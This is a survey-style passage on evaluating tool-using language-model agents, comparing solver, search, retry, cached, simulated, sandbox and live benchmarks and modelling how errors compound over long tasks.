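A rule against repeating restaurants would help, but at most about 23% of the greedy plans could have passed, because only that share respected the minimum stay at the chosen accommodation. Each tool call is right or wrong by itself, whereas the choices in an itinerary affect one another. A cheap room may require a stay longer than two nights, and replacing it may exceed the budget. Choosing the cheapest option one item at a time handles such conditions poorly, but other kinds of search can consider them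 together.

### Solvers and plan checkers

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an SMT solver for the search, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions or proves that none exist. A language model first turns the user's request into a list of steps and then into code. The code looks up the travel data and states each condition formally, for example that a three-day trip has its first journey on day one and its last on day three. The solver then looks for a combination of flights, rooms and meals that meets every condition.

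In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same 1,000 TravelPlanner tasks without a solver. They also trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour.

| Method | Model | Plans meeting every condition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | None | 0% |
| Tool loop | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| All information supplied, no tool calls | GPT-4 | 4.4% |
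| Tool loop | o3 | 11.3% |
| Tool loop | GPT-5 | 21.2% |
| Tool loop after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 56.9% |
| Solver | GPT-4 | 90.2% |
| Solver | Claude 3 Opus | 93.9% |

GPT-4 gained only 3.8 points when it received all the information in advance, which ruled out tool exceptions. It gained another 85.8 points when a solver took over the search. Most of its difficulty on this benchmark was therefore in combining the conditions, and would have remained even if every tool call had run without an exception.

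GPT-5's result supports the same conclusion. It delivered a plan in 99.8% of cases, so the tool loop rarely stopped it from finishing, but most of its plans broke at least one condition. Qwen3-32B passed only 0.6% of tasks before it was trained inside the loop, and the training helped a great deal. It used just 180 tasks and the same 30-step limit that Zhang and colleagues set.

The solver approach also has drawbacks. Hao and colleagues had to write detailed examples showing the model how to translate a request into code. With a weaker translator, Mistral-Large, the pass rate fell to 67.8%, although 97.0% of the plans it delivered were correct. The solver took about 38 seconds on average for the validation tasks it solved, and 1.3% of all the tasks exceeded a 30-minute limit.

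A solver can also make interaction more useful by identifying which conditions conflict. Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible holiday requests and simulated users with various preferences. With the solver's explanations, GPT-4 found an acceptable change that made the trip possible in 78.6% of cases on average. A version without the solver did so in 25.2%, though it had only one round of suggestions instead of up to ten. Listing every permitted call cannot resolve such requests, because the agent has to learn why the trip is impossible and then propose a change.

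Formal logic isn't essential if a program can check finished plans. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, used such a checker with Gemini 1.5 Flash on TravelPlanner. A single attempt succeeded on 5.6% of tasks. Generating independent plans until one passed the checker, up to a limit of 800, raised this to 55.6%. An evolutionary search with the same limit succeeded on 95.6%. It kept promising plans, combined them and revised them in response to the checker's comments.

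If each attempt had a 5.6% chance of success on every task, 800 attempts would solve nearly all of them. Since 44.4% remained unsolved, the chance on many tasks must have been close to zero. Here the method that used feedback scored 40 points higher than blind repetition, which is much stronger evidence that adapting helps than any result in the tool-calling study. However, the feedback was unusually good because the checker applied the benchmark's own rules. Lee and colleagues left out a set of calendar-scheduling tasks because enumeration could solve them.

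Other methods have since come close to the solver. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a system that takes GPT-4o through fixed stages of retrieval, planning and correction. The system passed 91.1% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks, compared with 93.3% for Hao and colleagues' method. Results on *TREK* (2026), a newer benchmark, show that travel planning is not yet solved. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6's plans were physically possible in 86.3% of cases but met all the traveller's needs in only 50.7%, so satisfying many conditions at once was still the hardest part.

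### Searching inside the loop

A language model can also search while it uses tools. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that a ReAct agent follows only one path and can get stuck after a mistake, repeating a bad call or inventing a tool. They therefore built a depth-first search in which the model, at each point, either continues or gives up on the current branch. If it gives up, it returns to an earlier point, sees what it has already tried there and writes a different call. The search ends at the first path that works, so it uses fewer calls than exploring all the branches in parallel.

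*What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) compares this depth-first search with ReAct on two datasets. The search raised the success rate by an average of 30.76 points but used nearly three times as many tokens. Both the extra attempts and the better use of error messages may have contributed to the improvement. However, one model, Deepseek, chose invalid tools much more often with the extra exploration.

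Unlike the brute-force program, this method reads every response, so it is a real competitor to ReAct in a dynamic test. It still depends on harmless calls, because going back removes a call from the model's current path but does not undo it in the outside world. For example, if the abandoned branch booked a flight, the user still has the ticket.

### Retrying and doing nothing

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate agents with repeated attempts on HumanEval, 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. The "retry" baseline calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops when the code passes those tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so that later attempts vary more. The costs below are for all 164 problems, averaged over five runs.

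| Method, using GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, which debugs code step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, which searches a tree of solutions | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming was about as accurate as the best agent and cost less than half as much. Reflexion, which writes notes about its errors, did no better than a single attempt. The simple baselines use only whether the code passed the tests, so there was little sign that analysing errors helped on these problems. Kapoor and colleagues say it might help on harder ones.

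A retry can succeed without any new information, even at temperature zero. Kapoor and colleagues used that setting for every retry and still gained 2.4 points, because models are not perfectly consistent at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent at this setting will keep repeating its errors, which may be true of most errors but not all.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an even simpler baseline, an agent that returns empty responses. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed, and the grader accepted an empty response as a correct refusal.

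The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful, since it may have solved tasks that require action and failed some that do not, but we can't tell from the overall score. *TREK* avoids this problem by scoring impossible tasks separately. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of them, and these refusals do not count towards its score of 46.2%.

### When search is a fair comparison

A brute-force baseline shows how much of a score is available without the skill that a test is supposed to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues use "task validity" for the requirement that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has that skill. The travel-planning task is a reasonable test of working out tool calls from a conversation, and the fine-tuned models show that there is room to beat brute force. It fails the requirement as a test of handling exceptions, because a program that cannot handle any exception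 has an F1 of 81.9.

The brute-force result would not carry over to many other tasks. In the flight-booking example, `BookFlight` needs a flight number such as F3633405. If every number is an F followed by seven digits, there are ten million possibilities, and only the response to `FlightSearch` shows which are real. Even with that response, a program that called `BookFlight` for every listed flight would book the user on all of them.

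Calling every tool is impractical when the set is large, even if each call is harmless. Qin and colleagues collected 16,464 interfaces to online services. If a task needed four of them, a program that called all 16,464 once would have a precision of about 0.02%, even if it supplied all the right arguments. Many such services also charge for calls or limit how many can be made.

Where search is possible, a fair comparison gives it and the agent the same tools, information and spending limit. Information includes access to a checker and any rules about the task that a programmer built in. The travel-planning comparison used the same tools and scoring, but the search program had guaranteed syntax and probably a built-in route. Giving the agents a worked answer and having software format their calls would have removed much of that advantage. Measuring how well agents handle exceptions, however,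 would require changing the tasks so that an agent could not pass without using what the tools returned.

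## Benchmarks that fix the history or the tool responses

Real tools break and their answers change, which makes it hard to test agents consistently on tasks that depend on what the tools return. Benchmark designers have tried giving every agent the same correct history, storing or simulating the tools' responses, and building artificial tools they control completely. All of these make scores easier to repeat, but they also remove some of the exceptions an agent would meet in real use.

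### One step at a time from a correct history

Shen and colleagues ran their gold-history evaluation, in which every step starts from a correct record, on ToolBench. The grader compares the agent's reasoning and action at each step with the annotated ones. Three of the measures are:

- decision accuracy, the share of steps at which the agent rightly chooses between calling a tool, answering and giving up
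- action match, the share of steps at which its action is the same as the annotated one
- argument F1, which measures how far its arguments overlap with the annotated ones.

Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to test α-UMi, a system in which one small model plans, another writes the tool calls and a third writes the answer. They also ran a live test on ToolBench, in which a language model judged whether the agent had completed each task. The static figures below are for tools that appeared in the training data, and the agents in the live column used depth-first search. All figures are percentages.

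| System | Decision accuracy | Action match | Argument F1 | Live pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-UMi, 13B | 87.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 | 72.7 |
| α-UMi, 7B | 88.9 | 58.9 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| ChatGPT | 83.3 | 58.7 | 45.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | 80.3 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 71.1 |
| ToolLLaMA, 7B | 77.0 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 66.7 |

(The live figures are averages of the scores for ToolBench's six groups of tasks. Shen and colleagues print a lower average for ToolLLaMA, 60.7, which does not match its group scores.)

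The larger α-UMi comes first in the live test and on two of the three static measures, but other systems rank differently in the two tests. ChatGPT beats GPT-4 on decision accuracy and action match, while GPT-4 is 6.3 points ahead in the live test. With ReAct, which follows a single path as the static test does, GPT-4's live lead grows to 17 points. ToolLLaMA has the lowest static scores, but in the live test it slightly outperforms ChatGPT with search and trails it by 11 points with ReAct.

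The static test may partly reward resemblance to whichever model wrote the annotations, because an agent gets no credit for a different but equally sensible step. Shen and colleagues name ChatGPT as that model in one place and GPT-4 in another. If it was ChatGPT, ChatGPT may lead GPT-4 only because its steps resemble its own annotations. α-UMi and ToolLLaMA were also trained on ToolBench trajectories, which should help them match the annotated steps.

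A gold history keeps network blocks, broken services and exhausted quotas from distorting the comparison. It can also isolate causes that a live score would mix together. Halving ToolLLaMA's maximum input to 4,096 tokens lowered its action match from 47.6% to 19.5% and raised its rate of invented tool names from 4.0% to 33.9%. No tool had failed, and the input contained none of the model's own mistakes, so the likely reason is that the full history no longer fit within the limit.

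Two of Shen and colleagues' live examples show what a benchmark misses when an agent never has to continue from its own choices. In one, a single-model agent treats its search for dive sites in Thailand as failed, then calls a tool that ranks cities by crime. In the other, α-UMi switches from a broken video-search tool to one that works. With a gold history, neither recovery would affect the score. The tester could put a failed call into the history, but the agent would not have made that call itself and would still have only one step in which to respond.

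### Why ToolBench scores could not be repeated

ToolBench's original test calls live services through RapidAPI, an online marketplace. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments months later with the same settings. On one group of tasks, ToolLLaMA with depth-first search had originally passed 57.0% and GPT-3.5 had passed 54.5%. In the repeat, ToolLLaMA passed 34.0% and GPT-3.5 passed 53.2%, which reversed their ranking.

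Guo and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of the 16,464 interfaces. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. This figure understates the services' reliability, since about a quarter of all the calls failed because of errors in ToolBench's local copy of the documentation. Roughly another 30% failed for other reasons, including lost connections, changed parameters and refused access.

The grader was unstable too. GPT-3.5 labelled each task solvable or unsolvable, and an agent automatically passed any task labelled unsolvable. In one run of 200 tasks with depth-first search, GPT-3.5 labelled 68 tasks unsolvable and graded only 17 answers as solving the task, yet the pass rate was 50.5%. When an agent attempted the same tasks without the search, GPT-3.5 labelled as few as 23 of them unsolvable. Part of the apparent benefit of search therefore came from the grader labelling more tasks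 unsolvable. Shen and colleagues used ToolBench's evaluation method for their live test, so their live ranking is not a reliable standard for judging the static one.

### A cache with a simulator behind it

StableToolBench replaces the live services with a server that handles each call in up to three stages:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same tool with the same arguments.
2. If it finds none, it calls the real service.
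3. If the real service is unavailable, it asks GPT-4 Turbo to write a response, using the tool's documentation and up to five real examples.

The server saves any new response for later runs. Guo and colleagues also had three language models judge which of the 1,100 tasks were solvable, kept only 765, and made GPT-4 Turbo the grader. When people checked the grading, GPT-4 Turbo had judged answers correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5, so about a quarter of its judgments were still wrong.

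An agent can easily make a valid call that isn't in the cache, for example by searching for flights from "Ithaca, NY" when the recorded search used "Ithaca". A simple lookup table would return a stock reply. StableToolBench instead tries the real flight service and, if that has closed, has GPT-4 Turbo invent a list of flights. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions require an empty error field and a response with "practical content", so the simulated search normally succeeds. Guo and colleagues accept this because they want the response to be reasonable rather than true. A simulated weather service, for example, needs to give a plausible temperature and not today's, although in real use an invented temperature would be a silent failure.

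A bad call may succeed in the same way. Guo and colleagues identify failed calls by searching responses for certain words, including "parameter". If the server uses this rule to decide whether the real service has worked, an error message containing that word about the date "March 8th" could send the call to the simulator, which would return flights, and the agent would never learn of its error.

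How often an agent needs the simulator depends on which agents filled the cache. The finished cache held 164,980 responses and answered about 97% of calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, but only 76% to 78% of calls from newer models using depth-first search. An earlier version had 92% as many responses but answered only about 35% of calls from either group. The last additions therefore accounted for most of the final coverage, presumably because they came from similar agents attempting the same tasks. An agent that makes unusual calls would get more of its responses from the simulator, so its test would be somewhat different.

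The server makes scores stable. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools in the original setup, success fell considerably. With the new server, GPT-4 with depth-first search scored 69.7% when every tool worked and 69.9% when half were disabled, because the simulator supplied the missing tools' responses. This stability helps in comparing how agents plan, but the benchmark hides almost all of the effect of tool failures.

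A simulator that imitates working tools poorly can also lower an agent's score, even when nobody has injected a failure. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on real requests and responses to simulate tools. They had a language model rate simulated responses from 1 to 10 on how well they fitted the documentation and the request. For services outside the training data, GPT-4o's imitations averaged 5.93 for successful calls and 2.06 for failed calls, while the trained simulator's averaged 6.86 and 8.28. On 158 new tasks whose real tools all worked, agents did about as well with the trained simulator as with the real tools, and much worse when GPT-4o simulated them.

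Depth-first search raised ToolLLaMA's pass rate by 12.7 points in the 2024 version of StableToolBench, but by only 0.1 points in the 2025 version, which used the trained simulator. Guo and colleagues suggest that fewer services were failing, so retries had less to fix. If so, the drop is evidence that search helps mainly by recovering from exceptions. However, the 2024 server already supplied responses for most failing services, and search still helped there. The grader also changed between versions, so the cause is uncertain.

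The 2025 simulator can reject a call with a missing argument, but Guo and colleagues left out connection problems, which they acknowledge are common in practice. Researchers still use the older arrangement. *Notation Matters* (2026), for example, describes tests on StableToolBench with cached responses and a GPT-4-based simulator for calls the cache does not cover.

### From the form of a call to the state it leaves behind

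The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with static tests and later added dynamic ones. According to Salesforce, which worked with the Berkeley team on an audio version, the first version checked the form of calls, the second added functions and prompts from hobbyists and companies, and the third added tasks with several turns. The fourth version dates to July 2025, according to *bfcl_eval*, G-REPA's copy of the project's software.

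*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* checks single calls using an abstract syntax tree, which represents the parts of a piece of code as branches. A program converts the agent's call into such a tree and compares its function name and arguments with the reference. The functions don't have to run, so the method can cover thousands of them. In these tests, the agent generates its answer in one pass. The checker can reject correct calls, and *Switchcraft* (2026) gives examples.

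The multi-turn tasks run in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel-booking service. In each turn, the agent calls tools and reads their responses until it stops or reaches a limit. The grader then runs the gold calls separately. According to *Switchcraft*, a turn passes if the environment ends in the same state as it does after the gold calls, and if the agent's results include everything the gold calls returned. An agent can therefore use a different sequence of calls, or correct a failed call, and still pass. In Zhang and colleagues' travel test, by contrast, one extra call failed a turn.

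The tools respond to the agent, but the user's messages come from a script. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) shows how this can distort the results. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories remove a value or a function that the task requires, so the agent should hold back and ask, but BFCL never scores the turn where it should do so. GPT-5.4 got 34.0% on the 800 multi-turn tasks, below open models with as few as 9 billion parameters. Yet it was the best of seven models at deciding when to act. It attempted the call in 83.4% of turns that had all the necessary information and held back in 78.0% of matching turns that did not. Telling another model to ask before guessing improved its decisions by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories.

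Recent scores on single-request and multi-turn tests are far apart. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model scores 95.5% on simple Python calls and 76.5% on BFCL's "live" calls, which are single requests that use the publicly contributed functions. Its multi-turn score is 21.9%. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports a multi-turn score of 1.00% for EngGPT2. However, LLM Stats' *BFCL_v3_MultiTurn* page lists MiniMax M2.5, a larger open model, at 76.8%.

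These gaps cannot be attributed to exceptions, because the two parts of BFCL use different tasks and a multi-turn conversation passes only if every turn passes. The records in *Switchcraft* suggest an average of about 3.7 turns per conversation. An agent with an independent two-thirds chance of passing each turn would then pass about 22% of conversations, close to the small model's score.

Other features of the live loop also lower scores. In *Switchcraft*'s experiments, every model except Kimi-K2.5 kept calling tools until it reached the limit of 21 calls. GPT-5.3-chat, for instance, repeatedly used the `echo` command to report its answer. These extra calls can make the agent fail a turn it had already completed, even if every call succeeds. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reports that BFCL cut short between 1 and 62 of the 200 long-context conversations for each open model tested, because the model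 had run out of steps or its input had grown too long. These conversations all count as failures.

Training can move single-call and multi-turn scores in opposite directions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, one round of fine-tuning on unfiltered data cut the model's accuracy on single calls by 57 points on the original functions and 18 on the contributed ones. Its score on the basic multi-turn tasks rose by 9.5 points, a gain that a test of single calls would have missed.

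### A sandbox that returns errors

BFCL's simulated environments are an example of a sandbox, a set of tools that runs entirely under the tester's control. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that returns a structured error message when a call has a malformed argument, an invalid tool name or the wrong structure. The run then continues, for up to eight turns. The "March 8th" search would get an error in this sandbox, whereas StableToolBench might return invented flights. However, the sandbox's music tools, which come from ToolBench, use cached results.

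They tested versions of Qwen3.5, an open model, on 200 tasks about finance, research projects, supply chains and music. The table gives the average number of calls per task, the share of calls that failed, and the share of tasks for which the agent gave any final answer.

| Model | Calls per task | Failed calls | Tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, without reasoning | 7.11 | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| 4B, with reasoning | 6.37 | 6.1% | 41.0% |
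| 9B, without reasoning | 6.80 | 19.6% | 25.0% |
| 9B, with reasoning | 5.52 | 0.07% | 53.5% |
| 9B, trained on calls and answers | 4.04 | 0.07% | 86.0% |
| 9B, trained on calls, answers and reasoning | 6.68 | 0.05% | 17.5% |

In the first four rows, models with fewer failed calls answered more tasks, which fits the view that exceptions lower success. But agent errors cannot explain why the model in the last row answered the fewest tasks, because its calls almost never failed. It averaged 6.68 calls in a test with only eight turns, so it may often have kept calling tools until its turns ran out. Agent errors also cannot explain why the 9B model with reasoning left nearly half of the tasks unanswered, because it too made almost no failed calls.

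The answers that agents did give weren't necessarily good, either. No model matched more than 10% of the numbers in the reference answers. Ouajdi and colleagues compared these numbers by position, so an agent could lose credit for giving the right numbers in a different order.

Stronger models also failed often in a larger sandbox. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, wrote 59 environments as Python programs that always give the same response to the same call in the same state. With cooperative users, clear requests and no outages, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 44.9% of tasks. Yang and colleagues analysed four models' failures and found that the most common problem was calling tools in the wrong order, such as changing a record before looking it up. This result partly reflects strict scoring, because a run must include all the essential gold calls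 in a permitted order as well as reach the right final state.

### Live tools whose answers change

Some tasks only make sense with live tools. One task in Yin, Shen and colleagues' *LiveMCP-101* (2025) is to find the five most recently opened unresolved issues in a public software project. A stored answer would soon be out of date, so an agent that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

Yin and colleagues therefore store a plan for finding the answer to each of their 101 tasks. A language model drafted the plans, and the researchers spent about 120 hours in total correcting them. During a test, two agents run in parallel on the live tools. The reference agent, GPT-4.1, follows the plan exactly, while the tested agent receives only the request and a set of 76 to 125 tools, many of them irrelevant. A language model then compares the two results. If someone opens a new issue an hour before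 the test, it should appear in both results.

GPT-5 did best of the 18 models tested in 2025, succeeding on 58.4% of all tasks, 86.7% of the easy ones and 39.0% of the hard ones. Newer models would probably do better, but their scores would not be strictly comparable with these because the tools and their content have changed since. A fair comparison would require running the old and new models at the same time.

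Running the agents in parallel handles changing answers better than failing tools. If a service goes down for both agents, the reference result may be wrong or missing. If it fails only for the tested agent, the score partly reflects bad luck. The tester also cannot repeat the failure to see whether another agent would have handled it better.

### What each design is good for

Gold-history evaluation is useful for questions about single decisions, such as whether a new model picks better tools or writes better arguments than an old one. It is a poor predictor of whether an agent will finish a task, as the different positions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 suggest. It works best when each step has only one reasonable continuation.

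Stored and simulated responses let testers evaluate planning across thousands of services without depending on the live services. Testers should report what share of each agent's calls the cache answered, since agents with very different shares have effectively used different tools. The simulator also needs to reject bad calls, or agents will get credit for them.

Parallel live runs give the most realistic estimate of how agents perform at a particular time, but they take a lot of work to prepare and cannot show whether a failure came from the agent or from the state of the internet that day.

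A sandbox is the best of these designs for studying exceptions, because the tester can reset it, run a task normally and then run it again with one response changed. Its realism depends on what its designers include. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their environments leave out network delays, rate limits and changes to a tool's interface, so an agent could do well there without encountering a timeout. Runs can also differ when the tools are identical. *CAREFUL-Bench* warns that a model can vary between runs even when its temperature is almost zero, because the software that serves it handles many requests at once, and that long reasoning amplifies the differences. A tester who breaks one tool and sees the score fall by a point or two therefore needs to run both versions repeatedly before attributing the drop to the broken tool.

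## How one error affects the steps that follow

Long tasks give an agent many chances to make a mistake, so a low error rate per step can still mean a high failure rate per task. A short calculation can estimate this effect, but it assumes that every step has the same error rate. In a live run, one error can make the next more likely.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and it never corrects a mistake. It succeeds only if every step is right:

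$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$, the agent completes 60% of 10-step tasks and 36% of 20-step tasks.

Now suppose the agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do any harm. A step then turns out well if it was right the first time, or if it was wrong and the agent fixed it:

$$P(\text{success}) = [\,p + (1-p)r\,]^n$$

With $r = 0.5$, the figures rise to 78% and 60%. Repairing half the errors has about the same effect as halving the length of the task.

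| Steps | 95% accurate, no repair | 95% accurate, half of errors repaired | 99% accurate, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 36% | 67% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

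An agent that is 95% accurate on each step can handle tasks of up to 13 steps with a success rate of at least 50%, while one that is 99% accurate can handle up to 68. Two agents with almost equal scores on a test of single steps can therefore have very different success rates on long tasks.

Compounding makes scores for whole tasks lower than scores for single steps, in both static and live tests. A one-pass test that requires every call to be right also has a pass rate of $p^n$, because the agent has just as many chances to write a wrong call. Compounding therefore does not by itself make live scores lower than static ones. If both tests score whole tasks, the live score can be lower only if $p$ is lower in the live loop. Repair would raise the live score.

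### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every step is necessary and that one wrong step ruins the task. How much an error really costs depends on how the calls are connected. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, separate tasks whose calls are independent of one another from tasks in which later calls need the output of earlier ones. With ten independent calls and $p = 0.95$, an agent gets 95% of the calls right on average. If each call can only be right when the one before it was, the average share is

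$$\frac{p + p^2 + \dots + p^n}{n}$$

which comes to 76% for ten calls and 61% for twenty. An agent that stops at its first uncorrected error loses calls at the same rate, even when no call depends on another. The retry limit in the travel-planning study could have had this effect.

Steps are not independent either, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 91% on the rest. It completes 48% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% for an agent that is 95% accurate on every task, because its errors are concentrated in tasks that it would probably have failed anyway. The static travel results show signs of this clustering. Fine-tuned Mistral-7B found 90.1% of the gold calls, which would give a pass rate of 35% if every turn needed ten calls and errors were independent. It passed 57.6% of turns, although some of the difference must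 come from turns that needed fewer calls.

The assumption that agents never repair errors fails most clearly in live tests. *UItron*, a 2025 paper on an agent that operates graphical interfaces, reports that the same model consistently scored higher online than in static, offline tests. The paper's explanation is that a live agent can explore and recover, while a single mismatch in the offline test fails the whole task.

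### Situations that a gold history never contains

A gold-history score measures $p$ only in situations where every earlier step was right. A live agent is in much the same situation until its first mistake, apart from differences between its own history and the gold one. After the mistake, it may face situations the test doesn't cover. Suppose it skips the flight search and books an invented flight number. Its next input is a booking error or, worse, a confirmation for the wrong flight, and no gold history contains either.

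Researchers who train robots by imitation met this problem long before language-model agents existed. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which a learner $\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ in situations that the expert reaches. Let $J$ be the total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

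$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound is quadratic because the first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of the length.

An agent that is 99% accurate on gold histories has $\epsilon = 0.01$. In a 20-step task, it would make 0.2 wrong steps on average when tested on gold histories. If every live step after the first mistake is also wrong, the live average is about 2.0, and the bound is 4. In a 40-step task, the gold-history average doubles to 0.4, while the live average rises to 7.2.

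Real agents need not do this badly, since the theorem describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues also give a milder bound for a learner whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a badly formed search, because the expert would just send a corrected one, and large for booking the wrong non-refundable flight.

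Their training method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), aims for a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. In each later round, the learner acts for itself, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. The fine-tuned models in the travel study were not trained this way.

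A small change to the tools can also put an agent in an unfamiliar situation. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested models that had trained on recordings of a stronger model's runs. They changed only the actions' names and kept the descriptions of what each action did. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentLM-14b's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms and to 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols. In some failed runs, trained agents kept calling actions by their old names. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, improved slightly with both sets of names, so the tasks had not become much harder. Training on such recordings may not be the only cause, though, because GPT-5-mini also fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with the meaningless names.

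### Whether past mistakes cause new ones

An error can lower $p$ by putting the agent in an unfamiliar situation. A language model also tends to continue a text in the style in which it began, so a record full of errors may lead to more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier error isn't counted again.

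All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy, more than half of its runs would still have had no mistakes after 68 turns, so its accuracy must have dropped.

The drop could have come from the growing length of the input rather than from earlier errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

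Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the history filled with errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record, so they had less to imitate. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step was not enough to prevent the decline.

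The result is strong evidence about running totals but weaker evidence about tools, because the wrong answers in the history carried no error message, whereas an agent that sends a malformed date normally gets one. For a more realistic comparison, Sinha and colleagues went through annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) were of this kind. These figures depend on human judgement, and an agent may repeat a mistake just because it never knew the right action.

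### Repeating a call that has just failed

In very small models, the record of a failed call can make the same mistake more likely, even though an error message should make it less likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on tasks in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each test froze a task at the point where the model was about to make a call. Gumaan made a faulty version of the correct call, for example by dropping an argument or writing a date the way a person would. He then measured how likely the model was to write the faulty call, first with no attempt on record and then with that call and its error message on record.

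The four candidate calls compared were the faulty one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. After the failure, the probability of the faulty call rose on average from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced exactly the faulty call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked, and most of the increase remained. The text of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect, and the message for very little. The models were mainly copying the failed call. A program-repair test with real Python error output showed the same pattern in all three models tested.

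The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Nearly all the exact repeats came from the three models in the SmolLM2 family. Of the other three models, two never repeated a failed call exactly, and one did so in 3% of cases. Within SmolLM2, the probability of the faulty call after a failure fell with size, from 0.88 in the smallest model to 0.48 in the largest. A line through all six models suggests that the effect would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan sensibly advises against relying on the 38 billion figure.

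Larger models can have the opposite problem. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters a temporary fault, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the models did so in at most 37% of cases, although the figure also depended on how the error message reached the model. GPT-3.5's high repeat rate in the travel-planning loop may have the same cause as in Gumaan's models, but these experiments cannot show whether it does.

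A failed attempt may also affect a fresh attempt at the whole task. In Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and every later attempt, made with the failure still on record, succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is then

$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

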